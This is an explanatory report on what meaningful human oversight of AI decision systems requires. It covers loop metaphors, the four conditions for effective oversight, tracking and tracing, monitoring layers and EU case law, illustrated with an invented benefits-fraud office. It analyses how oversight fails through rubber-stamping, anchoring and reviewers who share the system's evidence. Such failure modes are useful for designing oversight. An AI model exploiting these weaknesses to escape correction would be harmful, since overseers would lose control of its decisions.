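# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions: what the person in charge must be able to know, judge and change

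## What is human oversight, and why add the word "meaningful"?

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system or its outputs and intervening to prevent harm or error. The person who does this is called the overseer, or a reviewer if they check individual decisions. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan or a diagnosis, and lawmakers have often responded by requiring that a person stay involved. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that more than forty government policies include some form of this requirement.

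The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, expects a human overseer to do more than be present. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as requiring at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production.

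Michigan's experience with MIDAS, a system its unemployment agency used to look for fraud, shows both why people want a human check and how little one can achieve. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. When no reply came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without any employee taking part. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where an employee had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that includes a person. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

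In an invented example, a benefits office runs its claims through an AI system, which flags 1,000 of them as fraudulent. The system is right about 900 and wrong about 100, and nobody knows which 100. An officer has a few minutes to review each flagged claim. She sees a fraud score and three listed factors, which might be an unexplained deposit, a change of address, and working hours that do not match the claim form. She could also open a file of bank records and employer letters, but reading it carefully would take most of that time.

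### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most writing on the subject describes the officer's position with a metaphor from engineering. In a remotely controlled machine, sensor readings travel to a controller and commands travel back, forming a loop that an engineer can extend to include a human operator. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), prepared for the European Commission, applied the metaphor to policy by describing three arrangements. A person *in the loop* must approve each decision, so no payment stops until the officer confirms the flag. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and can step in; payments stop automatically unless the officer prevents it. A person *in command* decides whether and how to use the system, which in the benefits office would be the director's job.

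Usage is looser than this. The expert group's definition of "in the loop", reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, is the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought often neither possible nor desirable. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase for anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would place on the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the metaphor for deployed decision systems, because a benefits decision does not flow back to the sources of its data as a command flows back to a robot, and because people find the phrase reassuring although it doesn't specify what the human does.

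In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If the decision goes through anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the role is corrective, like a switch. An older, influential scale of automation puts these roles one step apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Yet if an officer goes home early, no decisions go through at level five and all of them do at level six.

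Suppose the officer must approve every flag, and she clicks "approve" 1,000 times without looking. She is a gate, and no decision can go through without her, but the outcomes are the same as if the office had automated the click. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's outputs without judging them, so that the person's part changes nothing. Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates, and a mandatory click provides neither the preparation nor the position.

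They also hold that oversight is always a corrective role, because someone who must act for the process to run is part of what needs overseeing. The same person can hold both roles, but with some loss of critical distance. This is a proposal about how to use the word "oversight", and one can accept the point about clicking without adopting it. An officer who must confirm every flag, and who reads the files and rejects the bad ones, is doing what people want from oversight even though the process can't run without her. There is also a practical reason to call anyone assigned the task an overseer, whether or not they are prepared for it. Doing so leaves open how well overseers perform, while the stricter usage would partly settle that by definition.

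According to the same paper, an overseer who watches without intervening can still provide good oversight if she would have stopped a defective output. A long run of approvals therefore does not prove rubber-stamping. To judge her oversight, one has to know what she would have done with a bad case.

Which decisions a person can change depends on when they intervene. An officer who acts before a payment stops can keep that claimant from losing it. A supervisor who reads the logs every week can only adjust the system for later claimants. A director who sets the system's limits in advance shapes a whole class of decisions without seeing any of them.

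How much a person can contribute to the result also varies. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the human as an outside source that a program queries, and count a query as real only if more than one output could follow from it. In their example, a driver uses a route planner. If it offers one route, which the driver can only take or ignore, the driver is a trivial monitor. If it offers several and the driver picks one, the human acts at the endpoint. If it prompts the driver for the departure time and the passengers, and revises its suggestions after each answer, the human is involved throughout. They favour the involved kind, though they concede that it makes the process harder to predict and explain. The benefits officer acts at the endpoint, since she can confirm a flag or clear it but had no say in which claims reached her or which three factors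 appear on the screen.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who put a person into such a process rarely state the purpose, and that without one nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding. They identify nine possible roles. The most familiar is correcting factual errors, bias, and outputs that are sound in general but wrong for the case at hand. For example, a program that estimates surgical risk may assume that blood transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A person may also be there to give reasons for the decision, carry responsibility for it, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or slow the process down. The remaining roles are taking over in an emergency, showing that somebody has done something about automation, keeping a job, and helping users deal with the machine. Job protection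 is a current motive, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop provisions as a significant new trend in American state bills, and one that unions see as a vital protection.

What an officer needs depends on the purpose of her oversight. To correct errors, she must be able to override the system by rejecting or changing its output, and she needs evidence that could reveal a mistake. Crootof and colleagues point out that if she is there to give the claimant reasons, she needs insight into the machine's decision but no power to change it. She can fairly be held responsible only if she has power, information, judgement and time. An officer without them can still take the blame for the people who designed or bought the system, which makes her what the literature calls a "liability sponge".

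It is harder to say what a human needs in order to protect people's dignity. Some hold that having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more palatable, that the human matters because she can take account of the claimant's circumstances or hear an objection. On that view, she needs much the same things as someone who is there to correct errors. Someone who is there only to slow the office down needs almost nothing, since a compulsory ten-minute delay would work as well.

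People who argue about oversight often confuse these purposes. An agency can truthfully report that a person signs every decision, which may satisfy those who want to slow decisions down or have a name on the form, while its critics are asking who would have caught a mistake. Information becomes critical when the person's role is to correct, explain or answer for the result.

### Where the word came from

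Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive included a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule was partly meant to protect dignity. Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar cited by Crootof and colleagues, saw in it a fear that a person's "data shadow" would come to stand in for the person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, kept the word "solely", which could let an organization avoid the rule by having a clerk rubber-stamp its decisions. Regulators responded by reading a qualifier into the rule. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) interprets a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human intervention, and the legal tests now depend on whether the intervention was meaningful.

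Campaigners against autonomous weapons also adopted the word "meaningful", for a similar reason. British ministers had assured Parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so control in this thin sense was "clearly not sufficient". It called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and set minimum requirements. The operator must have information about the target area, the likely effects of the weapon, and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group added that control stops being meaningful when a system undertakes several attacks that each require timely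 consideration. An officer with 1,000 flags to review and a few minutes for each has a milder version of that problem.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. By early 2016 states had held two meetings on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons, with a third to come, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each strike. Article 36 itself did not insist on the word "meaningful". It listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and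 "necessary" as terms for the same or similar concepts, in a briefing quoted in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Philosophers later gave the phrase more structure, with conditions they call tracking and tracing. In policy, people have mostly used it as a placeholder, to insist that a human's mere presence is not enough before they have agreed on how much control to require.

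### Meaningful and effective

General AI policy adopted the placeholder "meaningful" and added a second adjective, "effective". Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input be "meaningful", Wilson and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "effective" oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. These definitions overlap heavily, since better decisions are a positive outcome.

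A clearer distinction is between the person's part in a decision and the results over many decisions. Oversight is meaningful when the overseer exercises judgement and that judgement can change what happens. It is effective when it improves outcomes. Oversight can be meaningful without being effective, or the reverse. Suppose the officer opens the files and judges each claim herself. She clears 60 of the 100 honest claimants, but she also mistakenly clears 80 of the 900 fraudulent claims. Her oversight is plainly meaningful. The number of honest people who lose their benefit falls from 100 to 40, but the total number of wrong outcomes rises from 100 to 120. Whether that counts as effective depends on how one weighs a missed fraud against a wrongful accusation. Or suppose the office tells her to clear every flag with a score below some cut-off, and most of the system's mistakes turn out to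 have low scores. Results improve even though nobody has judged any of the claims, so the oversight is effective but not meaningful.

The informational basis of a decision in this office is everything the decision rests on: the claimant's data, how the system processed those data, the score it produced, and the bank records and letters in the file. The officer might *reconstruct* that basis by working out which information led to the flag and how. She might *compare* the flag with evidence from outside the system, and *assess* whether the whole basis is accurate, complete, relevant and sufficient to justify stopping someone's income. She or the claimant might then *contest* the result by giving reasons to someone with the power to change it. Does a duty of meaningful oversight presuppose that officers can do these things in practice, in the minutes they have, or can an officer's part be meaningful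 when she has only a score, three factors and a button?

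## What must an overseer be able to know and do?

An officer with a fraud score, three listed factors and a button can stop a wrongful accusation only if the button works, she can tell which accusations are wrong, she is alert enough to act, and she wants to get it right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these four conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Other researchers have since used the list, for example in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Baum and Laux say in general terms that an overseer must be prepared and in a position to intervene, and the four conditions specify what that requires.

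### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. There must be an action that would prevent the harm, and the person must be able to take it. The person must also know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it, and must want to prevent it. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm is avoided only by luck.

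Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that rates university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a rating and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, as causal power. The officer at the benefits office would have a pseudo-option if she could click "reject" but the payment stopped anyway and her rejection went into a queue that nobody reads.

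Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision one faces. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it, and what would happen if she did. Suppose the officer's reject button works, but she sees only a score, and every score on her list is equally high. She can clear anyone she likes but has no basis for choosing. If she clears 100 claims at random, on average 10 will be honest and 90 fraudulent.

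Self-control means that an overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can uneventful work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that no normal person could stay focused. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex still has self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it.

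An overseer has fitting intentions if she means to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. The paper's example of a failure is a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Conflicting duties can also compromise an overseer's intentions, though less severely. A hiring manager whose job is to invite the best candidates may hesitate to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A benefits officer with a monthly target for confirmed frauds would face the same conflict.

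Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Part of this is true by definition, because they count her knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve her objectives. They deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given place, on the grounds that a factory and an admissions office need different things. An office can therefore use the list to find out why its oversight is failing, but not to decide how many minutes or which documents the officer should get. They also treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, but their conditions describe the overseer's position more than her results. Because she could meet all four and still misjudge some claims, the conditions come closer to describing what makes her role meaningful than what makes it effective.

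In their view, the first three conditions are also the conditions for holding someone morally responsible, hence their slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An office that withholds the file from its officer therefore has weaker grounds for blaming her. People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding concerns what participants felt, which may differ from what they knew.

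A measure can help meet some conditions for oversight and undermine another. If the officer must explain her decisions, she will probably pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may confirm flags she doubts because she can't think of a good enough explanation.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, and it starts with the whole arrangement of people and machines before turning to any one overseer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if the process behind their action responds to reasons and is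 their own. A person acting under a phobia lacks this control because good reasons don't change what they do, and a victim of brainwashing lacks it because the process is somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does so depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The benefits system could have the same defect even if it were right about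 900 flags in 1,000. If fraudulent claimants in its training data often moved house, it may flag people for moving, and an honest claimant who moved would get the same flag as a dishonest one.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all act in good faith, nobody is in control, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. In the benefits office, the supplier's engineers might know that the system does badly with people who have just moved, but assume that an officer will catch the mistakes. The officer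 knows she will be held responsible for them but has never heard of the problem.

These conditions demand less of the officer than the four conditions in one respect, since they don't require anyone to look at individual decisions. A weapon or a benefits system could be under meaningful control because people chose carefully where to use it. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. The account also doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. A minister who wants to cut spending and a tribunal that wants proof of intent would set different tests for the benefits system.

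The account gives users a duty that begins before any decision reaches them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would let them do the right thing, but didn't, may be responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent. Since pilots can't inspect everything, designers also have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. The officer's check would be to ask, before she starts on the 1,000 claims, what kinds of honest claimant the system tends to flag.

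### Monitoring and intervening

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out how an organization could put such requirements into practice. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, adopts the four conditions and adds that training, design and working conditions make them possible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, presents the participants' fuller framework, which judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

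Gaube and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, which depends mainly on what the overseer can know, and intervention, which depends mainly on what she can do. In their framework, monitoring can fail because information is unavailable or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misinterprets it. Suppose one of the 100 honest claimants has moved house and his former landlord has returned his rental deposit. The system lists an unexplained bank deposit and a change of address. The officer may have no access to the bank record that names the landlord, may miss the line on a crowded page, or may mistake the landlord for an undeclared employer.

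Even if she gets all this right, she can still fail to help him if she lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, which Gaube and colleagues call a lack of capability. The action may also not be feasible. For example, if only a supervisor can clear a flag, and the supervisor is away until after the payment date, the officer cannot get it cleared in time, even if her judgement is correct.

The framework also distinguishes three levels of ambition for oversight. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, such as when a claim contains foreign bank records that the system can't process. *Error detection* is harder because the overseer has to find wrong outputs that look like all the others. *Synergy*, the most demanding level, means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

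An overseer can succeed at error detection and still fall short of synergy. The officer who cleared 60 honest claimants but also 80 fraudulent claims caught more than half of the system's errors, yet she left 120 wrong outcomes, compared with 100 for the system alone. To leave fewer than the system while still clearing those 60 people, she would have to clear fewer than 60 of the 900 fraudulent claims, an error rate below 7%. An office that counts a wrongful accusation as twice as bad as a missed fraud would still consider her results an improvement, because the damage fell from 200 to 160. An office therefore has to decide whether it wants its officer to catch the system's errors, reduce the total number of errors or reduce the weighted damage before it can say how much she must know.

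### Reconstructing, comparing and assessing

Neither Sterz and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues spell out what a reviewer should do with the information behind a single decision. This report divides their knowledge requirement into the abilities to reconstruct, compare and assess, which makes it easier to see what the officer gains from each thing the office might show her.

To reconstruct the flag, the officer has to work out which information produced it and how. The score doesn't show this. The listed factors give her three inputs, but she can't tell how much each one mattered, whether the system had the right values, or whether the flag would disappear without one of them. The bank records and letters in the full file are evidence about the claimant and reveal little about the system. She needs a record of the values the system used and, ideally, a way to change one and see what happens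 to the score. Sterz and colleagues list log files and such what-if tools among the features that improve epistemic access, and they stress that understanding a system's inputs can be as important as understanding its output. With a good tool, the officer could mark the deposit as explained and see within a minute whether the flag goes away. An analyst would have to find out why the system gives any weight to a change of address, which might take days.

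To compare, the officer checks the flag against evidence that doesn't come from the system, or against her own independent judgement. If she sees only a score, she has nothing to compare it with. If she sees the factors behind it, she can ask herself whether a deposit and a change of address look like fraud, but her attention is limited to what the system selected. If she has the file, she can see that the deposit came from a landlord and that the tenancy ended the same week, so the two suspicious factors have one innocent cause. This takes time, some skill in reading bank statements and some knowledge of how claimants live. At five minutes each, 1,000 claims take about 83 hours, and adding a ten-minute phone call about every claim would triple that.

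She needs standards as well as facts to judge whether the basis of the decision is accurate, complete, relevant and sufficient. She has to know what the law counts as fraud, whether an honest mistake on a form qualifies, and how sure the office must be before it stops someone's income. If she has only the score and knows that nine flags in ten are correct, she can ask whether a one-in-ten chance of error is acceptable, but that is a policy question with the same answer for every claim on her list. If she can also see the factors behind the score, she can question their relevance, since many honest people move house. She needs the file to check accuracy and notice gaps. In the case of the man with the returned deposit, the mismatch in working hours, the third factor, is still unresolved. The claim form gives the hours he worked, and his employer's letter gives the hours in his contract. A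 careful officer would conclude that she doesn't have enough to decide and would ask for his payslips, which she couldn't do on a screen that offers only "confirm" and "clear".

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. An officer with the file and enough time can decide the claim from scratch without knowing how the system produced its score. An engineer may be able to reconstruct the score exactly but not know whether the claimant is honest. Correcting a wrong flag depends mostly on comparing and assessing, while explaining the flag to the claimant or repairing the system depends on reconstructing the score. People disagree about whether an overseer needs any of these abilities when the system is reliable.

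### Why the comparison needs an independent source

Checking an AI's output against a second source can reveal an error only if that source doesn't share it. Police wrongfully arrested Nijeer Parks after a face recognition search. Garvie (2023) reports that the detective's only additional step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot. Because the software had already looked for faces that resembled the photo, finding that the two faces looked alike added almost no new evidence.

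An eyewitness may not catch a facial recognition error. In a New York case described in ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image*, the software returned six possible matches and an examiner chose one. Detectives put his photo in a lineup, although a report warned that the match was not probable cause for an arrest. The victim picked him, and the police arrested the wrong man. She had her own memory of the crime, but the software had supplied a lookalike for her to recognise. The ACLU of Minnesota quotes Detroit's police chief acknowledging that going straight from a search result to a lineup can "taint" it, and the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes the wrongful arrests of at least seven people to such lineups. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology, and a count of known failures gives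 no error rate, but the flaw in the procedure is still clear. An alibi would be a better check, because looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent person more likely to have been at the scene.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a way to measure what a second source adds. Let *D* be the decisions already on the table, here the system's flags, and *V* some further information. *R* stands for the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with what is in the brackets. The value that *V* adds is then

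*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*).

Suppose we measure the result by the number of correct outcomes among the 1,000 flagged claims. With the flags alone, the best policy is to confirm them all, which gets 900 right. If fraud remains the likelier explanation under every combination of the listed factors, that is still the best policy however carefully the officer studies those factors, so their added value is zero. Suppose also that the files contain an innocent explanation for 70 of the honest claimants and a false but convincing one for 20 of the fraudulent ones. An officer who clears only those 90 claims corrects 70 of the system's errors and introduces 20 new ones. The total rises to 950, so the files' added value is 50 correct outcomes.

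Under the formula, a reviewer without independent evidence can still add something if she uses the same information better than the system does, for example by realising that a deposit and a move belong together. But an office can't count on this happening often if it bought the system because the system handles such data better than staff do.

When a reviewer and an AI system rely on the same evidence, the system can even make her decisions worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats the AI's recommendation as fresh evidence when it partly rests on things the person already knows. A cruder system, for example, might flag every claim with an unexplained deposit. If one claimant in ten is committing fraud, and such deposits are nine times as common among them as among honest claimants, a deposit raises the probability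 of fraud from 10% to 50%. The flag adds no information, but an officer who has seen the deposit and counts the flag as separate evidence arrives at 90%. In the model, a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is high, the person with the AI's advice never does better than the better of the two deciding alone. These results are theoretical, but they assume a mistake that experimenters have observed in people combining information from several sources.

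A long file doesn't guarantee that the officer has independent evidence. If the employer's letter came from the same payroll database that the system used, an error in the database will appear in both, and the officer will see no discrepancy. Sterz and colleagues also point out that a high score can act as an anchor, making people selectively notice whatever fits it. An officer who sees a score of 95 before reading the file may therefore not judge the evidence independently, even if it came from an independent source.

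A more encouraging example comes from child-protection hotlines, where the software can draw on large amounts of administrative data and the worker hears the caller's account (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline where the tool sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the tool was miscalculating inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and workers could look up the correct history themselves, which may explain why they relied less on those scores.

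### Knowing the case and knowing the system

The officer also needs to know what kinds of errors the system tends to make, which she can't learn from any single claimant's file. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 flagged claimants have recently moved, and that the system wrongly flagged 60 of them and 40 of the other 850. The error rate is 40% for those who have moved and under 5% for the others. If ten officers share the work, each sees about 15 people who have moved, about six of them wrongly flagged, and may never find out which six, so none of the officers is likely to notice the pattern.

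An officer who knows about the pattern can use the same 83 hours far better. She could spend 20 minutes on each of the 150 claims from people who have moved and still have more than two minutes for each of the rest. But 90 of those 150 claims are fraudulent, so she has to go back to the files to find out who is innocent.

Finding the pattern takes different information and different skills. Somebody has to investigate a sample of flags thoroughly enough to learn which were wrong, and then compare the results across groups of claimants. That person should also look at claims the system did not flag. The officer never sees those, so she can't know how much fraud the system misses or whether it treats similar people differently.

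Gaube and colleagues assign these tasks to separate layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In one of their examples, a system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound causes transcript errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks the sound quality and transcript error rate for each applicant, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different groups and can stop the system. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. To correct one score, a person mainly needs to know the case, but retraining the system, withdrawing it or showing that it discriminates requires knowing the pattern across cases. Someone taking over from the system needs a little of both, because they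 have to know the limits of its competence and what is happening in the current case.

Dividing the work this way is sensible because few people can interpret both a bank statement and a table of error rates by group. But it also recreates the situation that worried Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which one person knows the system's limits and another answers for its decisions. Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in the hiring case and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. They recommend clearer role definitions and accountability mechanisms. In the benefits office, the analyst who discovers the 40% error rate has to tell the officer who is about to confirm the next flag, and someone who understands the finding must have the authority to stop the system.

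## When does the law treat a person's part in a decision as meaningful?

Data protection law applies stricter rules to decisions that a machine makes alone than to decisions in which a person takes a real part. An organisation can therefore benefit from presenting a decision as partly human, however little the person contributes. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review can keep a decision from counting as solely automated, and it can also be something the law requires. Most of the law on what makes a person's part "meaningful" comes from disputes over whether a decision was solely automated, in which a regulator or court has to decide whether an officer who clicked "approve" took part in the decision at all.

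### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping someone's benefit does. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* gives the three exceptions: an organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that can't rely on an exception needs a human to take a meaningful part in the decision.

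The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines of 2018 that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the decision. The authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", a line that the Dutch regulator quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention*. They also told organisations to record, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

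A benefits officer who sees a score and three factors, and has a working button to change the decision, has the authority to change it and, with some training, may be competent to. But if the bank records are in a file she never opens, she has not considered all the relevant data, and the decision probably still counts as solely automated despite her approval. Being able to open the file isn't enough, because under the guidelines she should consider the data, and with 1,000 claims to get through she may be unable to. The authorities didn't specify how many minutes a case needs, or how an inspector could tell whether an officer had considered the data or only glanced at it.

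In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen an exception but leave the threshold unchanged, because the proposed text keeps the word "solely". In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described decisions without meaningful human involvement as restricted by Article 22.

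### When a person signs but the score decides

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case (C-634/21) about a loan applicant whom a lender had refused after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

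The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could have asked only the lender to explain it, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to explain because it had made no decision. The court treated the score itself as a decision, which gave SCHUFA the duty to explain it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the country's senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), this means for officials that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final decision.

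It's hard to tell when somebody draws strongly on a score. Their rate of agreement with it is a poor guide, because a good reviewer will usually agree with a good system. In the benefits example, the files contain an innocent explanation for 70 honest claimants and a false but convincing one for 20 fraudulent ones. An officer who decides every case on the evidence can do no better than clear those 90 claims, so she confirms 91% of the flags. A colleague who never opens a file, and so decides nothing, confirms 100%, which is only nine percentage points more. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each would do with a file that contradicted the flag, and the SCHUFA judgment gives no method for finding out.

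After SCHUFA, many public bodies that use algorithms only to choose whom to investigate needed to know whether this was still lawful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, advised that it is, even without specific legislation, provided that the agency has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and that a person then judges, with meaningful intervention, whether consequences should follow. This is consistent with the SCHUFA judgment as long as the review is real, because the result then depends on what the reviewer finds. A problem arises when the flag itself has effects. In August 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to meet several conditions, including that significant consequences of being selected as a risk begin only after meaningful human intervention and that the selection not automatically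 have other significant effects. Suppose a benefits office suspends payments as soon as the system flags a claim, and an officer reviews the file three weeks later. The claimant has by then lost three weeks' income because of an automated decision, however careful the officer's review is.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that employees on a specialist team had investigated the cases. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not. In April 2023 it treated the deactivations as solely automated, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. It also ruled against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, in a parallel case about automated systems that profiled and penalised drivers. The Uber ruling matters for anyone designing a review process because the company needed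 evidence of what its employees did and what difference their work made.

### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, which the Dutch authority put out for consultation in March 2025, turns the short phrases of the 2018 guidelines into practical questions for organisations. Under the authority's broad reading of "all relevant data", reviewers may need information that the algorithm never processed, including what the person concerned tells them. They should also be able to add factors of their own. The authority warns that if they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated.

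In its examples, reviewers can catch errors without knowing how the algorithm works. They compare the algorithm's output with information it didn't have, or with a common-sense reading of the data. A fraud system may react to an unusually high amount caused by a misplaced comma, or to an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. Another system flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

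The authority nevertheless expects reviewers to have a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. It argues that a reviewer without this understanding would essentially have to evaluate the whole case again. That is more work, but an officer with the complete file and enough time can do it. The authority suggests asking whether reviewers know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, whether they have access to the data it used, and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. It also cites an Austrian court that required an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers so that they would not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

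In specialised fields such as medicine, one person may be unable to master both the decision and the technology. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore proposes a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. But *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), its summary of consultation responses, reports that some respondents found certain algorithms too difficult for reviewers to follow.

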